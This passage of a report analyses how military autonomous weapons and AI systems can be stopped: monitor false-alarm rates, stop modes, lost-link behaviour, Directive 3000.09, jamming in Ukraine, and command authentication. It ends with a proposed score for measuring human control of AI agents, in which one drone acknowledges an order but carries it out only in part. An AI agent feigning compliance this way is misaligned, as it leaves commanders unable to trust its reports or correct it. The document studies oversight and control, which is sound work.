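Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose one mission in 1,000 has a fault, and a monitor catches 99% of faults but also raises an alarm on 1% of fault-free missions. In 100,000 missions, it catches 99 of the 100 faults and raises false alarms on 999 of the 99,900 fault-free missions. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real.

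Catching every fault would barely help, since 100 of 1,099 alarms would then be real. The false-alarm rate matters far more, as does how often faults occur:

| Missions with a fault | False alarms on sound missions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |

The last row shows that if engineers make the weapon ten times more reliable without changing the monitor, almost every alarm is false.

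A low false-alarm rate is also harder to achieve than it looks, because a monitor checks many times during a mission. A monitor that checks once a second makes 3,600 checks in an hour. To keep false alarms to 1% of hour-long missions, it must raise no more than about one false alarm in 360,000 checks, assuming the errors are independent.

Operators soon learn that ten in eleven alarms are false. With each needless stop they lose a munition or a mission, and perhaps have to explain why to the commander. They may start to wait for a second sign of trouble, or mute the alarm. Distraction and misplaced trust can make this worse, but even an attentive operator who weighs the odds correctly will sometimes be right to ignore the alarm.

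When there is a 9% chance that a fault is real, stopping the system is worthwhile only if letting a real fault continue would do more than about ten times as much harm as a needless stop. A munition above a town easily meets this condition, because a needless stop wastes one munition, whereas a real fault may lead to a strike on a bus. But a needless stop could itself kill people if it shuts down an air-defence battery with missiles on the way.

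One remedy is to act only when two different monitors agree. If each has the error rates above and their errors are independent, about 91% of joint alarms are real, but the pair misses about two faults in 100, compared with one for a single monitor. In practice the improvement is usually smaller because the errors are not fully independent. For example, fog will cause errors in both monitors if they use the same camera.

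Another remedy is to make stopping easy to reverse. An operator who can pause a weapon for ten seconds and then let it continue loses little by responding to a false alarm, but one who can only blow it up will want to be sure first. Designers can therefore let a weak alarm trigger a pause and require stronger evidence for anything permanent.

### Ways to stop a weapon

Weapons can stop in at least six ways, which differ in what a person can undo afterwards and in the danger that remains.

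| Stop | What happens | Can a person undo it? | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The weapon keeps moving and sensing but cannot attack | Yes, at once | The enemy may attack in the meantime |
| Abort in flight | A munition breaks off its dive and climbs or diverts | Yes, while fuel lasts | It may attack again with the same fault |
| Return or land | The system leaves the area and comes down | Yes, after a check | It may travel with a live warhead |
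| Cut power | Motors, computers or both stop | Usually, if the system survives | An aircraft falls, and a vehicle may block a road |
| Self-destruct | A charge destroys the system | No | Blast and fragments |
| Self-neutralise | A built-in mechanism makes the warhead unable to fire | No | Someone still has to clear the explosive |

Holding fire is usually the best first response, because it removes the weapon's main danger without creating a new one. It works only if designers have separated the use of force from the system's other functions. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether an operator can take over only the use-of-force functions while the system keeps navigating and collecting sensor data. If one program controls both flight and targeting, the operator may be unable to stop the attack without also crashing the aircraft.

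An operator has only a short time to abort an attack. A munition that starts its final dive at 300 metres and descends at 50 metres a second reaches the ground in six seconds, and the abort must come early enough to leave it time to pull out. According to Just Security, operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, kept control until the final dive. If a fault appears after such a handover, a person has almost no time to react.

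Self-destruction and self-neutralisation suit munitions that nobody can recover. A self-destructing munition leaves no working warhead for the enemy or a child to find, but it explodes wherever it is. Self-neutralisation avoids the explosion but leaves an object that looks just like a live munition. Some mine treaties already set standards for such mechanisms.

Civil aviation has an example of a gentler safe state. AIN (2026), an aviation magazine, reported the first use in service of Garmin Autoland, which lands an aircraft without help from its pilots. A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure on 20 December 2025, and Autoland engaged when the cabin altitude passed a safe level, because low pressure can make pilots lose consciousness. The pilots had put on their oxygen masks and were awake, but they chose to leave Autoland engaged, and the aircraft landed at an airport in Colorado. The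 masks had already reduced the danger that triggered the system, but its response did little harm because the safe state was a normal landing. A system that cut the engines in response to the same signal would have been worse than having no system.

Armed forces also have to make sure that a weapon can reach its safe state from any other state. Directive 3000.09 uses the term "state transition matrix" for a table of the states a system can be in and how it can move between them. The Department of Defense warns that changes to this table may require new operational tests of the whole system. For instance, a software update might add a mode in which several munitions attack together. If the programmers forget to connect that mode to the hold-fire command, the command will fail in that mode even though it still works in all the others.

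### Flight termination on test ranges

Test ranges have the most demanding kill switches in regular use. A rocket, missile or large drone on a range usually carries a flight termination system, which ends the flight if the vehicle heads towards people. Before the flight, safety officers draw lines on a map that the vehicle and its debris must not cross. They track the flight with radar and satellite navigation. If the vehicle is about to cross a line, an officer sends a coded command to arm the system and another to fire it. On a rocket, explosive charges break open the tanks or stop the engine. A drone may instead cut its engine and lock its control surfaces so that it falls quickly, or release a parachute.

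The equipment on board is separate from the guidance computer, so a guidance fault cannot disable it. It normally has two receivers with their own batteries, and either receiver can end the flight. Some newer rockets carry an automatic version, in which onboard computers compare the rocket's position with the stored lines and fire the charges themselves. Steene and Jenks's space-launch example was of this automatic version.

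The Range Commanders Council, which sets common standards for US test ranges, requires 95% confidence that the system would work at least 999 times in 1,000, a reliability of 0.999. To demonstrate this by trials alone, engineers would need about 2,995 firings in a row without a failure, because 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is just under 0.05. Since that would mean destroying 2,995 rockets, engineers instead test the components under heat, shock and vibration, and calculate the system's reliability from the reliability of its parts and how they are duplicated.

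A shutdown command can work and still take effect too slowly. On the first flight of SpaceX's full Starship rocket in April 2023, the automatic destruct system fired its charges as intended, but the vehicle did not break up until about 40 seconds later. The delay hurt nobody because the rocket was over the sea.

Military AI guidelines set no comparable figure for off switches. Adopting the range standard would help less than it seems, because it covers only the last step in stopping a system. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of faults, operators act on 60% of real alarms, the radio delivers 95% of commands, and the switch works 99.9% of the time. The system would then be stopped in about 56% of faults. A perfect switch would raise that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while operators acting on 90% of real alarms would raise it to about 85%.

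On a test range, unlike a battlefield, debris falls in an area that safety officers have cleared, nobody is shooting, and a needless termination destroys only a test vehicle. The United States removes the remote-destruct option from its ballistic missiles when they go on alert. The usual explanation is that an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy the missiles in flight. A kill switch for an ordinary weapon carries the same risk on a smaller scale.

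### The time budget

The time between a fault and a stop has four parts: noticing the fault, deciding to stop the system, transmitting the command and waiting for it to take effect. Dividing the total by the time between attacks gives the number of further attacks before the system stops, unless it runs out of ammunition first.

Suppose a drone carries six missiles and fires one every 20 seconds, and a shared software fault makes it attack a civilian vehicle. The operator takes 40 seconds to notice and 20 to decide to stop the drone. The stop command takes one second to arrive and five to take effect, so the drone stops 66 seconds after its first wrong attack and makes three more in that time.

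A faster radio would not prevent any of the attacks here, because a delay of 65 seconds still allows three. If better displays cut the time to notice from 40 seconds to 10, the total delay falls to 36 seconds and the drone makes only one more attack.

Suppose the same fault makes 100 such drones malfunction at the same moment. If one command stops them all, they make 300 further attacks. If the operator has to stop each drone separately, and each additional command takes five seconds, the last drone gets its order more than nine minutes after the fault, when nearly all the missiles have been fired.

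| How the stop works | Delay | Further attacks, one drone | Further attacks, 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sends one command to all | 66 seconds | 3 | 300 |
| Operator stops each drone in turn | 66 to 561 seconds | 3 | 490 of a possible 500 |
| Monitor on each drone blocks the trigger | 2 seconds | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the monitors notice the fault. If they share software too, they may all miss it together.

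Faults may also appear at different times, for instance as each drone flies into fog. In that case the first failure is a warning, and the safest rule is for all drones with the same software to hold fire as soon as one of them raises an alarm. But under this rule, a single false alarm stops the whole group. If each working drone has a 1% chance of a false alarm during a mission, and these are independent, the chance of at least one among 100 drones is 63%, so the group would stop needlessly on most missions.

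Waiting until three drones raise an alarm reduces that chance to about 8%. But two drones may have attacked the wrong targets by the time the third alarm stops the group. A commander might accept that delay over open sea, where there is little else to hit, but not near a town.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a malfunctioning system can put people in more danger than the fault does. For example, an air-defence system that holds fire during an attack leaves its own side exposed. The Department of Defense allows for this in Directive 3000.09, which says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

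If an air-defence system malfunctions, a crew with only an on-off switch has to choose between risking shooting at airliners and risking letting missiles through. The crew needs options between full automation and shutdown. It could require a person to approve each shot if there is time, or restrict the system to objects that move as fast as a missile. A neighbouring battery could also cover the sector while the first one restarts. Stumborg and colleagues suggest designs of this kind when they ask whether people can adjust each function's autonomy separately and reduce it when a malfunction seems more likely.

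If an armed aircraft malfunctions over a town, the first step is to block the release of weapons, which is safe anywhere. If the flight controls still work, the aircraft can then leave the town and land, or come down at a place that planners chose beforehand. Cutting the power over houses would turn a targeting fault into a crash. Self-destruction would scatter the wreckage and perhaps set off the warheads.

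The choice is harder if the flight controls are failing as well. Ending the flight at once may kill people in the street below, but if the aircraft keeps flying, it could reach either open ground or a more crowded district. A stored map of population density would help the software choose, but it may not show that a market is open that day.

An enemy can also try to trigger the stop. If certain painted patterns set off the unfamiliar-input alarm, an enemy could stop an expensive drone with a few tins of paint. Making the monitor less sensitive would make this harder, but the monitor would also miss more real faults. An enemy could also forge a stop command, or jam communications if the system is designed to stop when it loses contact.

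### Human and automated deactivation

Assigning a time and an error rate to each link in the shutdown chain changes the Defense Innovation Board's argument over "human or automated" shutdown. Automated shutdown is faster and needs no radio. It isn't affected by fatigue and applies a geofence the same way on every mission, but it responds only to what its designers thought of measuring.

People can notice things that no one planned for. An operator might recognise a school uniform in the video feed, or a liaison officer might telephone to say that the convoy belongs to an aid agency, which an onboard monitor would not take into account. But the person needs a working link and enough time to stop the system, and the drones in the example above carried out three attacks in that time.

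The machine should make quick stops that a person can reverse, such as holding fire at the edge of a geofence. People should decide on permanent stops, such as self-destruction, unless waiting would endanger someone. They should also decide when the weapon can resume. It makes sense for Auto GCAS to return control automatically because a pilot is there to take it, but a targeting system that resumed automatically after a pause would still have the same fault. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether someone can verify that a system is safe after a malfunction, before it returns to service.

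It is less clear whether operators should be able to override an automatic stop. Auto GCAS has an override, and an air-defence crew under fire would want one. But a crew that has seen ten false alarms may leave the override on permanently. One compromise is an override that expires after a few minutes and records who used it. It would be safer to also require the commander's authorisation to override the limits on area and targets, because the commander set them.

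The most dependable arrangement makes inaction the safe choice, so that nobody has to detect a fault in time. Just Security describes two ways of running Altius, a family of drones made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene if something goes wrong. In a 2023 interview, however, its chief executive said that the operator has to make the final decision to engage or abort once the drone identifies a potential target. A distracted operator would let an attack go ahead under the first arrangement but not under the second, because the drone would still be waiting for a decision.

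Requiring consent also has drawbacks. The attack has to wait for an operator who may be slow or out of contact, and who can still approve the wrong target. The delay is usually tolerable for a drone that hunts parked vehicles, but not for a ship's gun that has seconds to hit an incoming missile. The ship's crew has to rely more on narrow target limits and an automatic cut-off.

### The interface clause of Directive 3000.09

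Directive 3000.09 turns part of the governable principle into a requirement for controls and displays. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give operators clear feedback on the system's condition, and it must include "clear procedures" for switching "system functions" on and off. The requirement covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. For weapons that need senior approval, officials check these points again before fielding.

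The requirement for feedback applies both to detecting a fault and to confirming a stop. Operators can notice a fault only if the display shows what the weapon is about to attack and which limits apply. After sending a stop command, they need to know whether it arrived and took effect, because from a distance a drone that has stopped firing on command looks the same as one that is between targets.

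The word "functions" is useful because it covers switching off the ability to fire while the aircraft keeps flying. But the clause doesn't say which functions an operator must be able to switch off, how quickly, or at what stage the procedure has to work. A programme office could argue that a munition without a radio complies if its crew can deactivate it until launch.

The directive comes closer to setting a time limit in its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Operators must be able to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. A programme office could turn this into a time limit for the drone with six missiles. If a second wrong attack would be unacceptable, the stop must take effect within 20 seconds of the first. A stop that takes 66 seconds would be too slow, however clear the buttons are. But the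 directive sets no threshold for unacceptable damage, and its broader definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that operators cannot override after activation.

Stumborg and colleagues offer a way to fill such gaps by rewriting their questions as contract terms that begin "the system shall". For example, their question about taking over only the use-of-force functions could become a requirement that the system block weapon release within two seconds of the operator's command while the aircraft continues to navigate. A tester could then measure the delay and reject a system that took five seconds.

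The directive also requires tests before fielding to show that developers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. If an operator reactivates a stopped weapon before developers have corrected it, the fault returns.

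## When communications are lost, jammed or hijacked

A remote kill switch works only if its command can reach the weapon, and an enemy will try to block it. Lost link is the loss of communications between an operator and an uncrewed system. The usual military cause is jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the operator's signal with radio noise, but hills and distance can also break the link. CSIS calls dependence on this link the critical weakness that uncrewed systems share, because most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course without it.

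The link carries commands to the weapon and video back to the operator, who needs the video to see when a malfunctioning weapon must be stopped and the command link to stop it. In Ukraine, video seems to be the more vulnerable of the two. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control links has not disabled the country's fleet of small drones, but that video remains an acute vulnerability for both sides.

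### Lost-link behaviours

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact, and how long it should wait first. The operator's station normally sends a short signal several times a second, and an onboard timer starts when the signals stop. If the timer runs for one second, the weapon will react every time it passes behind a row of trees. If it runs for a minute, a malfunctioning drone that fires every 20 seconds can make three more attacks. A staged response avoids this choice. The software blocks new attacks at once, keeps the drone flying for perhaps 30 seconds in case the signal returns, and only then starts the full response to lost contact.

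The mildest response to a lost link is to hold: an aircraft circles and a ground vehicle stops. Holding gives the link time to recover, but an aircraft that circles inside a jammed area stays jammed until it runs out of fuel. Returning to base takes it out of that area, but the aircraft needs to know where it is, and false satellite-navigation signals can lead it somewhere else. Returning may also show the enemy where the crew is. Landing ends the flight quickly, but the enemy may reach the weapon before its owners do.

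Two other behaviours continue the attack. A weapon can go on to a target that a person selected before the link failed, but nobody can then call it off if an ambulance pulls up beside the target. Or it can carry on selecting targets itself. This preserves the most military value, but it is the most dangerous response to a fault because the faulty software then chooses what to attack and nobody can intervene. Self-destruction prevents capture, but if every drone in a force self-destructs when it loses contact, an enemy with a good jammer can destroy the whole force.

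The best choice depends on what is below the weapon, whether a person has already selected a target, and whether anyone can reach the weapon by hand.

| Mission when the link fails | Reasonable response | Why | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition over a town, no target selected | Land on empty ground with the warhead made safe | Any attack would be the software's own choice | Someone finds it |
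| Munition seconds from a radar in open desert that an operator selected | Continue to the target | Little can change in that time | The radar may be a decoy |
| Reusable armed drone over its own side's territory | Return with weapons locked | The route is known and the drone is worth saving | False navigation signals |
| Armed ground robot near the front | Hold position with the gun locked | A vehicle that drives on may hit someone | Capture |
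| Drone with secret equipment over empty sea | Self-destruct if it cannot return | Wreckage endangers nobody | Loss of the drone to a brief fault |
| Ship's missile defence, cut off from headquarters | Carry on selecting targets within its limits | The crew can still switch it off by hand | It may misidentify an aircraft |

A single munition can move through several of these situations in one flight, such as crossing a town on the way to the desert, so one factory setting is not enough. Planners can store different responses for different parts of the route and switch to "continue" only after an operator has selected a target. This adds settings that staff can get wrong, and testers have to check how the munition responds to a lost link at every stage of the flight.

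### The lost-communications clause of Directive 3000.09

In the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department once required certain weapons to be designed so that, with "degraded or lost communications", they would not autonomously select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. Under this rule, a drone that lost its link could continue to the target it had been given but could not look for another.

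The clause covered only semi-autonomous weapons on board uncrewed platforms or integrated with them, so it did not apply to a semi-autonomous missile on a crewed jet. More importantly, it did not apply to autonomous weapon systems, which select targets without an operator even when the communications link works. Even for the weapons the clause covered, the same directive let three senior officials approve a weapon intended for use outside the clause's limits.

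The 2023 version replaced the 2012 text and dropped the clause. Part of its effect survives in the rules on senior review. The Department of Defense now exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from that review only if it has no autonomous mode. A drone designed to start choosing targets when it loses contact has such a mode, so senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding, unless it falls under one of the exceptions, which are mainly for defensive weapons. Under the old clause, designers had a specific behaviour to build and testers had a specific event to test. The new text leaves the matter to reviewers, although it lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure.

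An autonomous weapon that has passed review is not required to do anything just because it loses its communications link. The time-and-area clause applies only if the weapon cannot stay within its commander's limits, so a munition permitted to search a valley for an hour can do so without any radio contact.

The revision also removed a safeguard that worked without communications. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that it exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if they were in the same place as people, who could shut them down by hand. The 2023 text also exempts weapons that defend a base from somewhere else or protect an uncrewed vessel. Operators may be able to shut those weapons down only through a communications link. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate response to the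 risks of autonomous weapons, including the security risks.

Neither version covers munitions that an operator guides by hand, and both give wire-guided weapons as an example. On a plain reading, this exclusion applies to many of the drones that pilots in Ukraine now steer by cable.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update that was due by early September 2026, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. HALO, a 2026 US bill, contains a broader rule on lost communications.

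### Jamming and fibre-optic control in Ukraine

Drones routinely lose their communications link in Ukraine, where they carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using a live video feed. Euromaidan Press (2025), summarizing a *Forbes* report, relayed an estimate that jamming brings down at least half of these FPV drones before they reach a target.

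One answer to jamming is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries both commands and video. A jammer cannot interfere with it, so the pilot can see the target and break off the attack until the last moment. This is the best available design for a kill switch. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so the drone still needs a programmed response to losing its link.

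Jamming remained a threat to drones after fibre-optic models arrived in 2024. In November 2025, The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which drew on Reuters, still described jamming that caused thousands of drones to crash. *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) for the French institute Ifri, therefore goes too far in concluding that fibre-optic drones made the contest between jammers and drones obsolete. Kostiuk and colleagues themselves call electronic warfare a continuous contest, and they report that poor communications hold back ground robots, which remain experimental.

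### Drones that finish the attack alone

The other way to deal with a lost or jammed signal is to let software fly the last stretch. The pilot brings the drone near the target and marks an object on the screen. The software then tracks that object from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, whether or not the signal lasts. Ukraine's defence ministry describes such a handover from manual to autonomous control in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

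A published video shows the method in use. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the drone lost its signal several times early in the clip. Its display then showed that it was waiting for someone to confirm a target, and it locked on about six seconds later. A drone that landed when it first lost its signal would not have got that far. One clip cannot show how often the method works, and dramatic successes are more likely to be shared than misses.

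The evidence on hit rates is weaker than the evidence that these drones exist. Developers claim that 80% of their AI-guided drones hit their targets, but a National Guard drone commander who tested the technology told Forbes that his results were mixed. It is also unclear whether the 80% refers to all drones launched or only to those that get close enough to lock on. If it refers only to those that lock on, and a third never get close enough, then only 53% of all drones launched hit their targets.

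Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated that Ukraine's purchases of AI-guided drones came to about 10,000, or 0.5% of all its drone purchases, and thought the military wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). That would mean about a million drones, each three or four times as likely to hit its target as a remotely controlled one. Immunity to jamming would double the hit rate if jamming brings down half of ordinary drones, but would triple or quadruple it only if jamming brings down two thirds to three quarters of them. Otherwise, part of the gain must come from elsewhere, such as steadier steering or easier targets. A fair test would fly both kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming.

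Soldiers describe a real benefit, though in less precise terms. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that he had hit what looked like a tank about 20 kilometres away and could not have reached it without AI guidance. The military newsletter Trench Art reports that the technology spread widely among short-range FPV drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

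Independent researchers mostly find that a person still selects the target. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described Russia's Tyuvik drone, which its developers say can strike by itself after an operator has chosen the target. Kostiuk and colleagues, who interviewed soldiers and developers, found that AI mainly helps with steering, tracking and navigation while people keep control of lethal decisions. A year after the Tyuvik went into production, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) still reported that pilots flew the drones by hand until the final stretch.

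The possible exception is Russia's V2U drone, which CSIS describes as fully autonomous. CSIS states that Russia is already fielding such systems, but says in the same analysis that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". Both statements can be true only if the V2U chooses some of its targets but still depends on people for other parts of the mission. Besides jamming, staffing also creates pressure for more autonomy. A strike with a single FPV drone takes three to six people, and software that chose targets would free some of them.

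Most of the drones in use in Ukraine would therefore have complied with the American clause of 2012, since they finish an attack that a person began. But once a drone locks on to its target, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away flies for another 18 seconds. If better cameras allow it to lock on from two kilometres, that becomes 72 seconds, long enough for a car to drive up to the target.

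The tracking software can also jump from one object to another. If smoke hides a tank and the software then tracks the nearest vehicle instead, it has in effect selected a new target, even though nobody designed it to do so. A safer design breaks off the attack and steers for empty ground when it loses the original object. This design will hit fewer targets, because it will sometimes break off an attack on a tank that reappears a second later.

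### Forged and replayed stop commands

An enemy can block a stop command by jamming it, or forge one to shut down a force's weapons. To prevent forgery, the weapon has to check who sent each command. Usually, the operator's station combines the command with a secret key to produce a short code. The weapon's computer checks the code and ignores the command if the code does not match.

An enemy who cannot forge a code may still record a genuine stop command and resend it during the next battle. To prevent this, each command carries a number that rises with every message, and the weapon rejects any number it has already accepted. The code also covers the weapon's identity, so a command for one drone does not stop another.

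An enemy can recover a crashed weapon and take it apart. If every drone holds the same secret key, capturing one may let the enemy stop the rest. Digital signatures reduce this risk by using a pair of keys. The operator's station keeps the private key, which signs commands, and the drone carries only the public key, which checks the signatures. Taking the drone apart therefore doesn't give the enemy the key needed to sign commands.

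Keys that expire limit the damage if someone steals them from the operator. Staff can load new keys before each mission and let them expire soon afterwards. However, the keys must outlast the longest possible flight. If a munition has two hours of fuel and a key that lasts one hour, nobody can control it during the second hour. Designers can guard against that by locking the trigger when the key expires.

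Anti-tamper design protects the keys and software a weapon carries. Sensors can detect when someone opens the casing, and the electronics then erase both. But a shell fragment could set off the same sensors in flight. If the electronics only erased the data needed to check commands, the weapon would keep attacking and reject every order to stop. The sensors' signal should therefore also lock the trigger.

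The Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that could result from "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The 2012 version of its directive referred to losing control of a system to such parties. The current wording better covers a forged stop command, since an enemy who switches a weapon off interferes with it without taking control. The directive does not set a standard for how well the protection must work.

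A hijacker may want to redirect a weapon to the wrong target rather than stop it, so commands that change targets or boundaries should be protected at least as well as the stop command. Senator Gallego raised the danger of deliberately provoked incidents in his June 2026 letter, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he gave Hegseth two weeks to explain how the revised directive would protect against such risks.

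Security also conflicts with speed. A single command that stops 100 drones is the fastest remedy for a fault they share, but it is also the one an enemy would most like to steal. If each group of ten drones has its own key, a stolen key stops only ten, but stopping all 100 in an emergency takes ten commands. The number of people who must approve a command can depend on the damage a false one would do. One officer could order the whole force to hold fire, which is easy to reverse, while an order to self-destruct would need two officers.

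### The off switch as a military weakness

The military objection to kill switches is that an enemy could exploit them, either by jamming the signal a weapon needs from its operator or by forging a stop command. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, notes that part of the appeal of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are degraded or denied. A weapon that had to stop whenever it lost contact would be useless in those conditions.

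According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that nobody can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on "without prior approval". This restricts who may shut a system down, but still allows a commander to have that power. CSIS notes that the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their outcomes and take corrective action.

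The objection that jamming could disarm weapons with an off switch is strongest against weapons that shut down unless they keep receiving permission to continue. One jammer can disarm a hundred of these at once. A weapon that shuts down only on command keeps operating when jammed, because the command cannot reach it. To shut it down, an enemy would have to forge the command, which good authentication makes very difficult. So a force can fit every weapon with this kind of off switch without letting a jammer turn the weapons off.

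No command can reach a weapon that is both faulty and jammed, so protection has to come from onboard timers, ammunition caps and geofences, which need no link. These limits let the weapon fight through jamming for a period that its commander has accepted and then stop it. A geofence still needs a reliable position, which technology developed against jamming can help provide. Ukraine's defence ministry describes drones that find their position by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images. The same method could keep a weapon inside its boundary when satellite navigation fails.

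However, onboard limits cannot take account of later events such as a ceasefire or the enemy unit's surrender. If either happens ten minutes into an hour-long search, a jammed munition will keep searching for the other 50 minutes. A commander who expects jamming can shorten the search, or have an operator select the target before the weapon enters the jammed area. Both options mean missing some targets. The second is close to what Ukrainian pilots already do, and it leaves only seconds in which the weapon cannot be switched off.

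## Switching off decision-support software and commercial AI models

Shutting down a decision-support program may leave much of the danger in place, because its output has already gone to other people and machines. A munition, by contrast, is no longer dangerous once it is on the ground with its warhead made safe.

Suppose a headquarters uses software that proposes 40 targets a day from drone video and intercepted radio signals. A faulty update on Monday morning makes it mistake some grain stores for ammunition depots, so one proposal in ten is wrong. An analyst notices on Wednesday evening, after 120 proposals. By then aircraft have struck 30 of the targets, officers have approved another 50 for later strikes, and 40 are still under review. If the errors are evenly spread, three of the targets already struck and five of those approved are grain stores. Closing the program prevents new mistakes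 on Thursday, but the five approved strikes on grain stores go ahead unless somebody cancels them. More mistaken strikes go ahead if officers approve recommendations too quickly.

The program may also run in several places. Armed forces keep secret networks separate from unclassified ones, so a shutdown command on one cannot reach the other, and an administrator has to act on each. A unit in the field may have a copy on a laptop that connects only once a week.

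Other software may depend on the target list. A logistics program might order bombs to match it, and a route planner might steer convoys away from the supposed depots. When the list stops updating, these programs may fail, or they may keep using Wednesday's list as if it were current, which is harder to notice. If the headquarters has used the decision-support software for two years, many of its staff may never have built a target list by hand.

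The nearest real example is the US government's removal of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026, although the cause was a contract dispute, not a malfunction. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Three days after the president's order, the health department was telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Agencies should do this work before they need to shut a model down. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove the products from all systems and networks. It was still using them for classified work that month, Vincent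 reported, though the lawsuits may explain part of the delay.

### Five steps of a usable shutdown

The first step is to revoke the accounts and keys that people and programs use to reach the software. An administrator can cancel these centrally within minutes, but a program that logged in earlier may hold a pass that stays valid for hours, so passes should be short-lived. A disconnected laptop running its own copy of the software does not check whether access has been revoked, so somebody has to telephone its user. A licence that lapses unless the laptop renews it every few days would eventually stop the copy, but it would also take a working tool away from a unit that is cut off.

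Next, staff have to stop the actions already in the queue. The 50 approved targets are in a different program, which still works. If each target is tagged with the software version that proposed it, staff can put all 50 on hold with one command. Holding them is better than deleting them, since about 45 are sound. If an aircraft is minutes away from one of the targets, staff have to do this before revoking access.

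Queues are harder to handle with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions through other software. Stopping an agent after it has cancelled a fuel convoy but before it has ordered the replacement would leave a unit without fuel. Designers can reduce this risk by marking the points in a task where the agent can safely stop and by listing what a person must finish or undo if it stops anywhere else.

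The third step is to roll back to an earlier version. With ordinary software this means reinstalling Sunday's program. Developers replace a language model such as Claude with a newly trained one instead of patching it, so a rollback works only if somebody has kept the old model and the surrounding software still runs with it. A rollback also doesn't repair data. If the faulty version labelled grain stores as depots in a shared database, those labels remain, and restoring Sunday's database would erase three days of genuine reports. An older version may bring back a security hole that the update closed. If the fault lies in a sensor rather than the update, the old version will make the same mistakes.

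Staff then have to trace the affected decisions. In the example, 90 targets have not yet been struck. At half an hour each, five analysts need nine hours to recheck them all. If the software recorded which inputs led to each proposal, the analysts could recheck only the targets that relied on recognising buildings. If there are 20 of these, the work takes two hours. Staff also have to review the 30 strikes already carried out, to find out whom the strikes harmed and because later plans may count the three grain stores as destroyed depots.

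Last, the headquarters returns to a manual procedure. If its staff can prepare ten targets a day by hand instead of 40, the commander has to decide which ten matter most. The staff also need copies of maps, contact lists and source reports stored outside the software. A headquarters can test all this by switching the software off for a day during an exercise.

### Measuring control over AI agents

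An agent can be on, connected and apparently obedient while carrying out only part of an order. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) therefore proposes continuously measuring how well people control a military AI agent, instead of asking whether they control it. Its Control Quality Score combines six measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Measure | How Sahoo calculates it |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 1 minus the average gap between what operators meant and what the agent took them to mean |
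| Response to corrections | The change in behaviour divided by the change the operator ordered, compared with a target |
| Agreement on facts | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, as a share of a permitted maximum |
| Irreversible actions left | 1 minus the share used of a budget that the commander sets |
| Freshness | 1 minus the time since the operator last confirmed the agent's state, as a share of a permitted maximum |
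| Group coherence | The share of agents that respond correctly to test commands and act in line with their orders |

The score is the lowest of the six. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions, and between 0.2 and 0.4 they need permission for every action. Below 0.2, they enter a safe state. The system tests whether agents still obey by sending them small, harmless commands that look like ordinary ones. Separate software enforces the restrictions by taking tools away from the agents, so the restrictions don't depend on the agents' cooperation.

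Sahoo illustrates this with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds them false sensor data, three of them register a target that isn't there, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander orders them to disregard the target, but one drone acknowledges the order and moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, which limits all eight to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's contested assessments and blocks the false source, and the score recovers to 0.86. The restriction applied because the score is the lowest of six measures. Their average at the worst moment was 0.78, which would have called for more checking but no restriction.

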